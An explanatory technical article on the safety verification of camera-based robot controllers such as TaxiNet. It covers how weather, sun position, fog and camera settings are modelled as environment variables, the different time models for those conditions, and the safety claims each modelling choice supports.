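# Modelling weather, time of day and camera parameters in the safety verification of vision-based robots

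## A camera in a control loop, and what counts as a failure

A vision-based robot uses camera images to decide how to move. Examples include self-driving cars, some drones and a few experimental aircraft that taxi along a runway without a pilot steering. Safety verification means establishing, before the robot goes into service, that it will stay out of states its designers have ruled out, such as touching a wall or leaving the runway. Engineers have good methods for this when the robot reads its position directly from instruments. A camera makes verification much harder, partly because fog, the height of the sun or a mounting bracket that has slipped by a degree can change the image even when the robot is in the same place. The robot may then steer differently from the same spot, so an engineer checking its safety has to search or reason over the weather, the time of day and the camera parameters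 as well as the robot's position.

### Once round the loop

The state, written $x$, consists of the few numbers that specify the robot's physical situation, such as position, heading and speed. The camera image depends on both the state and the environment vector $e$, which lists conditions outside the robot's own state, such as fog density or camera pitch. A controller turns the image into a command. It usually contains a neural network, a function whose many internal numbers engineers have fitted to example images. The command moves the robot to a new state, where the camera takes its next image.

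Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, put one trip round this loop in a single line. With $S$ for the sensor mapping (state and conditions in, image out), $C$ for the controller and $f$ for the vehicle's dynamics, it reads

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\; C(S(x_k, e_k))\big)$$

where $k$ counts time steps. The awkward part is the feedback. A misreading at one step alters the place from which the camera takes the next picture, and so alters the next reading too. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, keep two problems apart for this reason. Open-loop verification concerns the outputs a network can give for a set of inputs, with nothing moving. Closed-loop verification concerns where the whole system goes. If $S$ simply returned $x$, the camera would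 drop out of the equation, and most of the verification literature has worked on exactly that case, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out.

### TaxiNet

A common example in this field is TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Boeing built it for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The name refers primarily to the neural network, but researchers also use it loosely for the whole system. The network takes a camera image and returns two numbers, the cross-track error and the heading error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines the cross-track error as the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error as its angle in degrees to that line.

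Researchers outside Boeing have since made their own versions. The usual set-up is a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, with the camera on its right wing. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, describe the aircraft by its sideways position $p_x$, its distance along the runway $p_y$ and its heading error $\theta$. The motion is

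$$\dot p_x = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u,$$

with $v = 5$ m/s, and the steering law is

$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat p_x - 0.44\,\hat\theta).$$

The dots mean rates of change, and the hats mark the network's estimates. (The 2022 paper prints the sine and cosine the other way round; its 2024 follow-up has them as here.) The tangent comes from the geometry of a wheeled vehicle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) sets the steering angle to $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, and the heading then changes at $(v/L)\tan\phi$, where $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels. $L$ is 5 m, so $v/L$ is 1 per second and only the tangent remains.

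This example assumes that the steering angle is in degrees, since the numbers make physical sense on that reading. If the aircraft is 4 m to one side of the centreline, pointing straight down the runway, and the network reads its position correctly, the law sets a steering angle of about 3 degrees towards the centreline. The nose then swings that way at about 3 degrees a second. The two terms cancel when the heading reaches roughly 1.7 degrees for every metre of offset, here 6.7 degrees, at which point the aircraft is closing on the centreline at about 0.6 m/s. As the offset shrinks, so does this heading angle. The law works this way as long as the network's estimates of offset and heading are reasonably accurate.

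Failure in this version means $|p_x| \ge 10$ m, the edge of the runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues from Boeing and Berkeley, used Boeing's much stricter limit of 1.5 m from the centreline. A run that strays 3 m from the centreline fails only under the stricter limit, so failure counts from different TaxiNet papers aren't directly comparable.

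### Why a camera resists verification

The most obvious obstacle is the size of an image. A standard way to verify a controller is to divide its input space into small boxes and compute the range of commands it can produce for each box. This is easy with two inputs, sideways position and heading, because 128 slices along each give only 16,384 boxes. But the TaxiNet camera in Chakraborty and Bansal's experiments produces images of 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 inputs. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) reduced the image by cropping out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converting the rest to grey, dividing it into 128 blocks, and keeping the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each block. They also shifted every image to the same mean brightness to help the network cope with different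 lighting. The resulting 8 × 16 image is hardly recognisable as a runway, but it is still too large to verify with boxes, because halving the range of each pixel once would give $2^{128}$ of them, a number with 39 digits.

An engineer would not want all those boxes either, because nearly every array of pixel values is static that no camera would ever produce, and a controller that misbehaves on static may work well on runways. But it is hard to specify which arrays to keep. Katz and colleagues note that specifying the plausible inputs would mean defining every image that looks like a runway. For a braking car, Cai and colleagues consider the requirement that the network correctly read every image with a car 5 metres ahead. The set of such images is hard to write down because it varies with the look of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

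One popular way around this is to take a real image, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and prove that the network's answer stays nearly the same. This problem is well defined and good tools exist for it, but it leaves out most of what happens outdoors. Katz and colleagues object that random pixel noise is a poor stand-in for a change of lighting or a skid mark. A low sun, for example, changes thousands of pixels together, by large amounts and in a pattern.

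The third obstacle is that nobody has an equation for $S$. The dynamics of a taxiing aircraft can be written in one line, but the relation between its position and the 216,000 numbers depends on the paint on the tarmac, the clouds, the lens and the electronics behind it. For simple scenes, such as bare lane markings, geometry provides part of the equation. For more complex scenes, verification has to use samples of $S$ or a substitute for it, and any guarantee then holds for the substitute.

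### Perception error and closed-loop failure

Safety verification has to include the control loop, because how often the network is wrong doesn't determine how dangerous its errors are. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that the same prediction error by a fast drone is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway. A perception error is the gap between the network's estimate and the truth, while a closed-loop failure is a run in which the vehicle ends up somewhere unsafe. Whether a perception error leads to a closed-loop failure depends on the vehicle's speed, the room it has to spare and the network's estimates from the images that follow.

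Suppose TaxiNet always estimates the aircraft's sideways position 2 m too high but gets the heading right. The steering law drives the estimated position to zero, so the aircraft settles into a path parallel to the centreline and 2 m to one side of it. The network is wrong in every image, but the aircraft never comes near the runway's edge. The run passes the 10 m standard but fails Boeing's 1.5 m standard.

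Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, checked how well perception error predicts failure on TaxiNet. They marked every starting state where the network's error exceeded a threshold and compared these states with those from which the aircraft leaves the runway. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with a large error, presumably because the rest of the system compensated for the mistake, and left the runway from others where the initial error was small. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch. This is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a camera system by testing its network on labelled photographs.

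Failure can happen even without a perception error. For example, an aircraft 9.5 m from the centreline with its nose 20 degrees outward moves sideways at 1.7 m/s and will cross the remaining half metre in about a third of a second. The steering law turns it at only about 16 degrees a second, so it will leave the runway however good the network is. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed the unsafe starting states twice, once with the real network and once with a perfect one, and attributed to perception only the states that were unsafe with the real network but safe with the perfect one. Fremont and colleagues dealt with the same problem by choosing starts from which the aircraft could always recover, at most 8 m from the centreline and at most 30 degrees out of line with it. When they re-ran the failures they had found, giving the steering law the true position instead of the network's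 estimate, every run met the requirement, which showed that the network had caused each of those failures.

### Falsification and verification

Falsification is the search for a bad run. The engineer picks a starting state and some conditions, simulates a run, checks the outcome and tries again, usually with an algorithm that guides the search towards failures. One bad run shows that the simulated system is unsafe, but even a thousand good runs do little to show that it is safe, because the starting positions and the light vary continuously and some cases always remain untested.

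Julian and colleagues supply a good illustration, using an early relative of the TaxiNet benchmark with different steering gains. They first ran 400 random simulations, 100 under each of four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about 1 m. That looks like a safe controller. Then they searched for small pixel disturbances, choosing each one to push the network's output as far as possible, and steered the aircraft more than 10 m off. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.028 per pixel was enough, sustained over 26 steps. With the limit at 0.027, the same search found no failure. Nothing about the controller becomes safe at 0.027; the search came back empty there, and a better one might not have. (The disturbances were also the kind of pixel noise that says little about weather.)

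Verification aims to prove that *no* permitted starting state, under *any* permitted condition, leads to failure. Since it cannot try infinitely many cases, it computes with sets. It encloses all the images possible from a box of states, then all the resulting commands, then all the next states. Each enclosure contains every possible case but may also contain impossible ones, so the proof is sound but an attempt can fail on a safe system. Akinwande and colleagues therefore sort the boxes of starting states into three groups. A verified box contains no failing start. A falsified box contains at least one, demonstrated by a simulated run. A box is unresolved if the search found no failure and the proof did not succeed, which is not evidence of danger.

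All of these verdicts are relative to a model of the camera. In the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that simulation and field tests can handle the full-size system but guarantee nothing, while formal proofs give a guarantee but need a mathematical description of everything in the loop, including the camera.

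### What a simulator supplies

Most of the evidence in this field comes from simulators. The TaxiNet experiments rely on the flight simulator X-Plane, and the emergency-braking experiments rely on the driving simulator CARLA. Fremont and colleagues used X-Plane both to render the view from the wing camera and to compute how the aircraft moves. Outside programs can control X-Plane's internal settings, so a script can choose the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day, place the aircraft anywhere on the runway and start a run.

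A simulator evaluates $S$ one point at a time, returning one image for one state and one set of conditions. Chakraborty and Bansal make use of the fact that the aircraft doesn't have to move, since a program can request the view from a million positions in any order. But these samples don't give a formula for $S$, and the simulator gives no bound on how the image changes between them.

The simulator's settings also need care. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so they excluded lower settings from their rainy runs. Including them would have meant labelling images of dry weather as "light rain".

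### Why the conditions have to be variables

Suppose an engineer proves that TaxiNet keeps the aircraft on the runway at noon under a clear sky. The proof covers the sensor mapping, from position to image, for that hour and sky only. At four in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow lies across the picture, so the mapping is different and the proof doesn't cover it. Tests are limited in the same way. Julian and colleagues drew the times of their 400 runs from between 9 am and 3 pm, so those runs don't show how the system behaves at dusk.

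Testing in a single worst-case condition is not enough, because the hardest weather can change with the time of day. Fremont and colleagues found that at 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky because of the shadow. Chakraborty and Bansal even found starting positions from which the aircraft fails in the morning and succeeds at night. An engineer who varies the cloud and the hour one at a time could therefore miss the bad combinations.

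The remedy is to treat the hour and the cloud as components of $e$, state the set $E$ of values they may take, and require safety for every starting state and every $e$ in $E$. This is a much bigger claim to establish, but readers can tell from $E$ whether dusk is covered.

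## How environment variables enter the sensor mapping

In the simplest version of the mathematics, weather and light reach the robot only through the image $I = S(x, e)$. With $\pi$ for the controller and $u$ for its command, the step from state and conditions to command is

$$u = \pi(S(x, e)) = \hat\pi(x, e).$$

The composed controller $\hat\pi$ takes a few numbers and returns a command, with the image as an intermediate step. For TaxiNet, this replaces 216,000 pixel inputs with the aircraft's position and heading and the entries of $e$, perhaps the hour and the cloud cover. There is still no formula for $\hat\pi$, but running a simulator and then the network gives its value at any chosen point.

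The engineer must then choose whether to fix $e$ at one value, keep it as an extra input, require safety for a whole set of values, or give it a probability distribution. These choices lead to different safety claims, which are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as "the system is safe". Below, $\text{Safe}(x_0, e)$ means that the run starting in state $x_0$ under conditions $e$ reaches no unsafe state within the time considered, and $X_0$ is the set of permitted starting states.

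### Four treatments of the environment vector

Chakraborty and Bansal define the environment as everything external to the robot, and they list weather, time of day and camera parameters among the examples. They then pick one value, $e^*$. With $e$ out of the way, $\hat\pi$ depends on the state alone, and methods built for robots without cameras apply. They compute the backward reachable tube, which is the set of starting states from which the system reaches an unsafe state within a given time. If the tube contains none of the permitted starts, the claim is that every permitted start is safe under that one condition:

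$$\forall x_0 \in X_0:\ \text{Safe}(x_0, e^*).$$

To study the effect of darkness, they repeated the computation for 9 p.m. and overlaid the two tubes. This works for two conditions, but covering every combination of five variables at ten values each would take 100,000 computations.

Chakraborty and colleagues kept $e$ as an argument instead and computed a single unsafe set made of pairs:

$$U = \{(x_0, e) : \text{not Safe}(x_0, e)\}.$$

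Their $e$ had two entries, the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the sky (clear or overcast), so it took six values in all. The set $U$ answers the question "from where, and in which conditions, does the aircraft leave the runway?" It contains no quantifier over $e$, and the engineer can add whichever one suits the purpose. Someone deciding whether to taxi tonight needs only the slice of $U$ for a clear night. Someone approving the aircraft for general use needs a start to be safe in every slice:

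$$\forall x_0 \in X_0\ \ \forall e \in E:\ (x_0, e) \notin U.$$

Here $E$ has six members, and dawn isn't one of them.

The mathematical basis for this treatment is a trick that Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, applied to vehicles without cameras. They treat each parameter as an extra, "virtual" state that never moves. For a camera system the enlarged dynamics would read

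$$\dot x = f\big(x, \pi(S(x, e))\big), \qquad \dot e = 0,$$

and the reachability computation handles $e$ like any other coordinate. Once it has finished, the robot can look up the unsafe set for the present conditions while it is moving. The lookup assumes that the robot knows $e$. It can read the hour off a clock, but fog density is harder to come by.

Adding an input can also make training harder. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to train one neural network to represent the unsafe set for all five of their runways, but training was unstable because the runways looked too different. They instead trained a separate network for each runway, keeping the time of day and cloud conditions as inputs but fixing the runway.

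Six sampled conditions leave gaps between them. Akinwande and colleagues close the gaps by requiring safety for every value in a continuous set. Their emergency-braking experiment lets the sun stand anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon, with a learned image generator in place of the camera. At each step they collect all the next states that any permitted $e$ could produce:

$$\text{next}(x) = \{\, f(x, \pi(S(x, e))) : e \in E \,\}.$$

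Since this happens afresh at every step, the claim covers every sequence of conditions as well as every single condition:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0\ \ \forall e_0, e_1, e_2, \ldots \in E:\ \text{Safe}\big(x_0, (e_0, e_1, e_2, \ldots)\big).$$

Geometric variables can be treated the same way. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds each pixel's value over a set of object movements in the scene, then propagates these bounds through the controller and the dynamics to bound the states the system could reach.

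Because the requirement must hold for every condition in $E$, one bad condition is enough to fail a starting state, however rare that condition is. If $E$ includes fog so thick that the camera image shows nothing, hardly any starting state with a moving vehicle will pass, and these failures will be little help in judging the controller. Much of the work therefore goes into choosing $E$.

The remaining option is to weigh conditions by how often they occur. With a probability distribution $P$ over $e$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, the claim becomes

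$$\forall x_0 \in X_0:\ \Pr_{e \sim P}\big[\text{Safe}(x_0, e)\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This may be the only claim that a useful system can satisfy, but it can hide a predictable failure. If fog comes on one day in a hundred, an aircraft that leaves the runway on every foggy day, and never otherwise, meets the requirement with $\delta = 0.01$. The claim also depends on $P$, which changes when the aircraft moves to another airport.

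*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the worry about $P$. Its model allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval, so the claim holds for every distribution within the intervals. A further step checks statistically whether a new deployment environment resembles the one behind the model. (The probabilities there describe the vision system's estimates of the state, with weather and light folded into them.)

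All these claims rest on assumptions about the world. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracts 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. In its account, an assumption connects a guarantee about a model to the deployed system in its actual conditions, including lighting and weather. If the assumption fails, the guarantee still holds for the model but implies nothing about the robot. The review found that papers frequently underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception. The contents of $E$ are one such assumption, and the way $e$ may change while the robot is moving is another, which gets less attention.

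### What the conditions may do during a run

A time model is a rule for how the environment variables can change over the sequence $e_0, e_1, e_2, \ldots$, and there are three basic rules. Under the constant model, $e_{k+1} = e_k$, as with a camera bracket that slipped before the run and stays slipped. Under the drifting model, $e_{k+1}$ lies within some distance $r$ of $e_k$, which fits fog that thickens over minutes. Under the redrawn model, $e_{k+1}$ can be any member of $E$, whatever $e_k$ was. This fits electronic noise in the camera, which is new in every frame.

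Every constant sequence is also a permitted drifting sequence, and every drifting sequence is also a permitted redrawn one. So a proof under the redrawn model covers the other two, and a failure under constant conditions is a failure under all three. However, a proof under constant conditions may not hold when conditions drift or are redrawn, and a failure under the redrawn model may not occur under the other two.

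A small example shows how much can hang on this. Let $p$ be a vehicle's distance in metres from its centreline, starting at 0. The camera system estimates $p + b$, where the bias $b$ comes from the light and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m. At each step the controller moves the vehicle by 1.5 times the estimated offset, back towards the line:

$$p' = p - 1.5\,(p + b) = -0.5\,p - 1.5\,b.$$

Suppose the vehicle must stay within 1 m of the line. The table gives its position when the bias stays at 0.5 m and when the bias switches between 0.5 and −0.5 m.

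| Step | Position with constant bias (m) | Position with flipping bias (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.750 | −0.750 |
| 2 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| 3 | −0.563 | −1.313 |
| 4 | −0.469 | 1.406 |

With any constant bias in the range, the vehicle stays within 0.75 m of the line and settles at a distance equal to the size of the bias. With a bias that may change at every step, it can exceed the limit at step two, and its worst-case distance approaches 1.5 m. The vehicle, the controller and the range of $b$ are the same in both columns, so the difference in safety is due only to the time model.

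Unrolling the equation shows why:

$$p_k = -1.5\left(b_{k-1} - \tfrac12 b_{k-2} + \tfrac14 b_{k-3} - \cdots\right).$$

The signs alternate because the controller overcorrects and crosses the line each time. The terms in this sum therefore partly cancel if the bias is constant, but all add up if the bias flips sign. This makes the choice of time model matter most for a loop that overshoots. With a gentler correction of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the signs no longer alternate, and the worst case is 0.5 m under either model.

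In the drifting model, the intermediate case, $b$ can move by at most $r$ metres from one step to the next. Pairing neighbouring terms in the sum shows that the vehicle stays within 0.75 m when $r$ is at most 0.25, and within $0.5 + r$ metres when $r$ is larger. The 1 m limit therefore holds as long as the bias moves by no more than 0.5 m per step. An engineer who can justify that bound doesn't need to assume constant light.

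Even when $b$ has a probability distribution, it matters whether its value is drawn once per run or at every step. Let $b$ be uniformly distributed over its range. If it is drawn once per run, the vehicle never passes 0.75 m. If it is drawn independently at every step, the vehicle is beyond the 1 m limit at about 2.7% of steps in the long run, so most runs of a hundred steps break the limit at least once.

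In their braking experiment, Akinwande and colleagues drew one sun height for each simulated drive used to train the image generator and kept it fixed throughout the drive. In the verification, however, the sun height can change freely at every 0.05-second step, so the proof allows for a sun that moves from the horizon to overhead and back ten times a second. The real sun climbs or sinks by at most 15 degrees an hour, or about 0.05 degrees over the 11.9 seconds that the analysis covers.

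The verification is still sound if the sun's height can jump during a drive, because a starting state that passes when the height can jump also passes when it is constant. But a starting state may fail only because of a sequence of sun heights that would never occur on a real drive. One remedy is to divide the range into ninety one-degree slices and verify each separately, which takes up to ninety times the computation. The sun's height can then jump by at most one degree, and the ninety results together cover every constant sun height.

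Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, studied the same distinction in a more abstract setting, where an agent acts on partial information and nature picks unknown probabilities from a permitted set. They call the time model "stickiness" and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind makes the probability change during the flight. In intermediate cases, nature can delay its choice but must eventually commit.

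Bovy and colleagues recall an older result that fixed and changing uncertainty give the same value if the agent sees the full state and nature's choice in each situation is independent of its choices elsewhere. They prove that this equality can fail when the agent sees only part of the state. Neither condition holds for weather, because the robot has only images to go on and the same weather affects the whole runway.

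The independence condition also shows that constant environmental conditions don't guarantee a constant error. Suppose the light never changes, but a shadow edge along the centreline makes the system overestimate the vehicle's distance from the line by 0.5 m on either side. The bias then has the same sign as $p$. Since the vehicle crosses the line at every step, the bias changes sign at every step, and the run follows the right-hand column of the table (up to a change of sign). The engineer therefore has to hold $e$ constant and let $S$ and the network determine the error at each position.

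### Degradations that persist and drift

Real conditions often mix the time models, and so does the Visual Degraded Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with degraded images. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the suite with seven degradations: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, pixel noise, low light and JPEG compression artefacts. At each control step, the current degradation persists with probability 0.8, so it lasts five steps on average. Otherwise, one of the other six replaces it, each with equal probability. While a degradation persists, its severity changes in small random steps (standard deviation 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) and stays within 10% of a base level. The environment vector therefore has an entry that persists (the type of degradation), an entry that drifts (its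 severity) and, for rain and snow, entries that are redrawn in every frame (the positions of the drops and flakes).

Fang and colleagues also ran the tasks with a single degradation for the whole episode, to show the effect of switching. They report the average reward over eight tasks. DreamerV3, which learns an internal model of its surroundings from images, scored 769 on clean images, 594 with a constant degradation and 562 with switching ones. FTR, which adapts itself to the images it meets during the test, dropped from 376 with constant degradations to 316 with switching ones. Their own method, which repairs each frame separately before the controller sees it, scored 719 with constant degradations and 730 with switching ones. Switching plausibly hurts components that carry information over from earlier frames, because the conditions they have adapted to keep changing.

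These average rewards don't show whether the system is safe, because an average can stay high while a few runs end badly. The suite also doesn't model real weather, since its conditions can change from snow to haze after five control steps. However, it supplies a fully stated distribution over sequences, which is required for the probabilistic claim. The persistence of 0.8 is a design choice, so an engineer who wanted a failure probability for a real site would have to measure the persistence there.

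### Conditions that are more than a change of picture

Rain degrades the camera image and makes the road slippery. In the formalism of Akinwande and colleagues, the environmental factors, which cover lighting and weather, affect only the camera. The dynamics have a separate set of disturbances, but the braking experiment sets these to zero and keeps the braking constants fixed, so full braking gives a deceleration of 7.93 m/s² in any weather.

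Weather's effect on braking matters even if the vision network is perfect. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m. Suppose it measures its distance correctly and starts braking 30 m from an obstacle. It stops nearly 5 m short on the dry road but hits the obstacle at 10 m/s on the wet one. A proof that covers rainy images but assumes dry-road braking would wrongly show that start to be safe. TaxiNet's equations also leave out the effect of weather on motion, as does the Visual Degraded Control Suite, whose degradations change the image but not the dynamics.

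The repair is to let $e$ into the dynamics as well:

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\ \pi(S(x_k, e_k)),\ e_k\big).$$

An engineer could instead leave $e$ in the camera model and let the road grip vary separately over its full range. This is sound, and it includes black ice, where the road looks dry but is icy. But it also combines clear, sunny images with the grip of a road in a downpour, and a controller may fail only on that combination. A shared variable links the rain's appearance to its effect on the tyres, but requires a model of how the two are related.

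Borquez and colleagues already allow parameters to affect the motion, by changing how strongly a vehicle can steer or how strong the disturbances are, and to change which states count as unsafe. In one of their simulations, a vehicle is fleeing from a pursuer when an engine fault halves its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. Its position at that moment is outside the unsafe set for a healthy vehicle but inside the set for a damaged one. A controller that looks up the new set takes avoiding action at once and narrowly escapes after the engine recovers. A controller that keeps using the old set steers for its goal and ends in a collision. Similarly, a car that is safe on a constantly dry road and on a constantly wet one may still be unsafe if the road turns from dry to wet halfway through braking.

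Although the camera is part of the robot, Chakraborty and Bansal treat its parameters as part of the environment. This is mathematically reasonable because camera pitch changes the image but is neither a state variable nor commanded by the controller. The camera's mounting position also affects the results. The TaxiNet camera is on the right wing, so it captures less of the tarmac when the aircraft is on the right half of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal found that the unsafe set was larger on that side, although it would have been symmetric with perfect perception.

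A mechanic can measure the camera's pitch before departure and tighten the bracket, so the range for pitch in $E$ amounts to a maintenance requirement. Fog can't be adjusted, so its range either describes the climate or sets a rule for when the car must stay parked. Pitch can also change during a run. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so the camera's angle to the road depends on the last command. The engineer then has to move pitch into the state, or let it vary freely at every step and accept a more pessimistic result.

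Scene content is the most awkward case because its effect depends on the light. In the TaxiNet experiments, a strip is painted at the side of the runway about 110 m along. In the morning, from certain starting positions, the network mistakes the strip for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip in the images with a tarmac-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely at night without the patch, since the strip was too dark to see. They then blended the brightly lit strip into the night image in varying proportions, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and the network's position error fell as the strip got dimmer. The failure therefore requires both the strip and daylight. Darkness has the opposite effect at 190 m, where the network loses the centreline at night.

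If $e$ contains only the hour, the runway markings are part of $S$, and the result holds for runways with markings like these. If $e$ also includes the markings, the engineer has to cover them jointly with the light, as with the cloud and the hour.

Even the position along the runway can be treated as either part of the state or part of the environment. Chakraborty and Bansal include it in the state, so the aircraft passes the misleading strip once, at 5 m/s. In the version Akinwande and colleagues describe, the state consists only of sideways position and heading, and the distance along the runway is part of the environment. If the environment can take any value at each step, the misleading strip can appear in every image of a run, or in every other one.

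## How weather, light and camera settings change the image

The light in a camera image starts at the sun, the sky or a lamp. It bounces off the road or runway, crosses the air, passes through a lens and lands on a sensor, whose electronics turn it into numbers. Every entry of $e$ acts at some point on this path. The sun's height acts at the start, fog acts in the air, a slipped camera bracket changes where each ray lands, and the exposure time acts at the sensor. Rain acts along most of the path because it wets the road, fills the air with drops and leaves some on the lens. Nobody has an equation for all of $S$, but several of these stages have good equations.

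### Sun, shadows and lamps

The TaxiNet experiments mostly describe the light by the hour. But the hour is only a proxy, because the image depends on the sun's height and direction and on the cloud. The sun's height $h$ above the horizon follows from

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H,$$

where $\varphi$ is the latitude, $\delta$ is the sun's angle north of the equator (from −23.4° in late December to 23.4° in late June) and $H$ is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon. Grant County's airport, where the simulated Cessna taxis, lies at about 47° north. The table gives the sun's height there and the length of the shadow of an object 4 m tall.

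| Solar time | Sun, 21 June | Shadow | Sun, 21 December | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 66° | 1.8 m | 19° | 11 m |
| 2 pm | 56° | 2.7 m | 14° | 16 m |
| 4 pm | 37° | 5.3 m | 1° | about 200 m |

At 4 pm the sun is well above the horizon in June but almost on it in December, so an engineer who varies the hour but leaves the date at the simulator's default tests only one season's sunlight.

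The direction of travel also affects the image. Runway 04 points roughly north-east, so an aircraft taxiing that way in the afternoon has the sun behind it and its own shadow ahead, which fits the finding that TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. If the aircraft taxied the other way at the same hour, its shadow would fall behind it and the sun would shine towards the lens. The angle between the sun and the camera also changes with the aircraft's heading, so it depends on both $x$ and $e$.

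Under thick cloud, light comes from the whole sky and cast shadows disappear, so the time of day matters much less until dusk. Sun height, sun direction and cloud cover together describe the light better than the time of day does, and results stated in those terms also apply to other dates and latitudes.

When the sun is in or just outside the frame, light scatters inside the lens and adds bright patches and a pale haze to the image. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) simulates this lens flare as one of its weather effects. Pixels that receive more light than the sensor can record return the maximum value, so a white line inside a saturated patch is not visible in the image.

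Lamps change the image abruptly, unlike daylight, which fades gradually as the sun sinks. When a light sensor or an airport worker turns on the runway lights, the image changes between one frame and the next. On a dark, cloudy afternoon this may happen an hour early, so the time of day doesn't determine whether the lamps are on, and they need their own on/off entry in $e$. Without one, a method that interpolates between an image at 5 pm and an image at 6 pm will produce images with half-lit lamps, which may never occur.

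### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the scene's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The second part, called airlight, is why distant hills look pale. Suppose each metre of fog removes a small fraction $\beta$ of the light passing through it and adds the same fraction of the fog's own brightness $A$. A surface that would have brightness $J$ in clear air then has, at a distance of $r$ metres, the brightness

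$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \exp(-\beta r).$$

This is the usual image form of Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924 and describes how contrast fades with distance. The transmission $t$ is the share of the scene's own light that reaches the camera. It falls from nearly 1 close to the camera, where the picture is clear, to nearly 0 far away, where everything has the brightness of the fog.

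The visibility $V$ is the distance at which a black object against the horizon has only just enough contrast to be seen. Such an object has contrast $t$ with the sky behind it. Koschmieder put the threshold of the human eye at 2%, so $\exp(-\beta V) = 0.02$ and

$$V = \frac{3.912}{\beta}.$$

When visibility is 100 m, $\beta$ is 0.039 per metre. At 50 m the transmission is $\exp(-1.956) \approx 0.14$, so an object retains about 14% of its contrast against the horizon.

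A runway marking is harder to see than this suggests, because its background is dark tarmac. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, with a white line at 0.6, tarmac at 0.2 and fog at 0.8, then at 50 m in this fog the line appears at 0.77 and the tarmac at 0.72. Their difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.057, which is 14% of its original value, as expected. But the line, which was three times as bright as the tarmac, is now only 8% brighter. A network that responds to ratios of brightness would stop detecting the line sooner than one that responds to differences.

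Meteorologists now use a different threshold. *Measurement of Visibility*, part of the World Meteorological Organization's guidance on instruments, sets it at 5%, partly because the runway markings a pilot looks for have less contrast than a dark object on the horizon. The formula becomes $V = 2.996/\beta$, and the same 100 m visibility then leaves 22% of the contrast at 50 m. Fog with 100 m visibility is about 30% denser under the 2% threshold than under the 5% one. If a requirement uses the 2% threshold and the simulator uses the 5% one, the tests will run in fog that is too thin.

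Labels such as "heavy fog" are even less reliable. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) converts to a $\beta$ of at least 0.003 per metre. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses "heavy" for visibilities of 300 to 500 m. Even at 300 m visibility, 61% of the contrast remains at a distance of 50 m under the 5% convention. The conversion from visibility to $\beta$ can also be wrong. The 2025 paper on refractive distortions gives 0.0375 per metre for 100 m visibility, but its own formula yields 0.030. This 25% error is five times the ±5% by which the paper varies the fog.

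The formula also needs the distance $r$ for every pixel. A simulator provides exact distances, whereas the construction-site dataset starts from photographs and uses a neural network to estimate them. The refractive-distortions paper assumes that depth falls linearly from 160 m at the top of the image to zero at the bottom. In the control suite of Fang and colleagues, haze depends only on the image row, so a car at 10 m and a building at 100 m get the same haze if they occupy the same row. That may be good enough for testing whether a controller still works with washed-out images, but it is a poor basis for claims about the distance at which a robot detects an obstacle.

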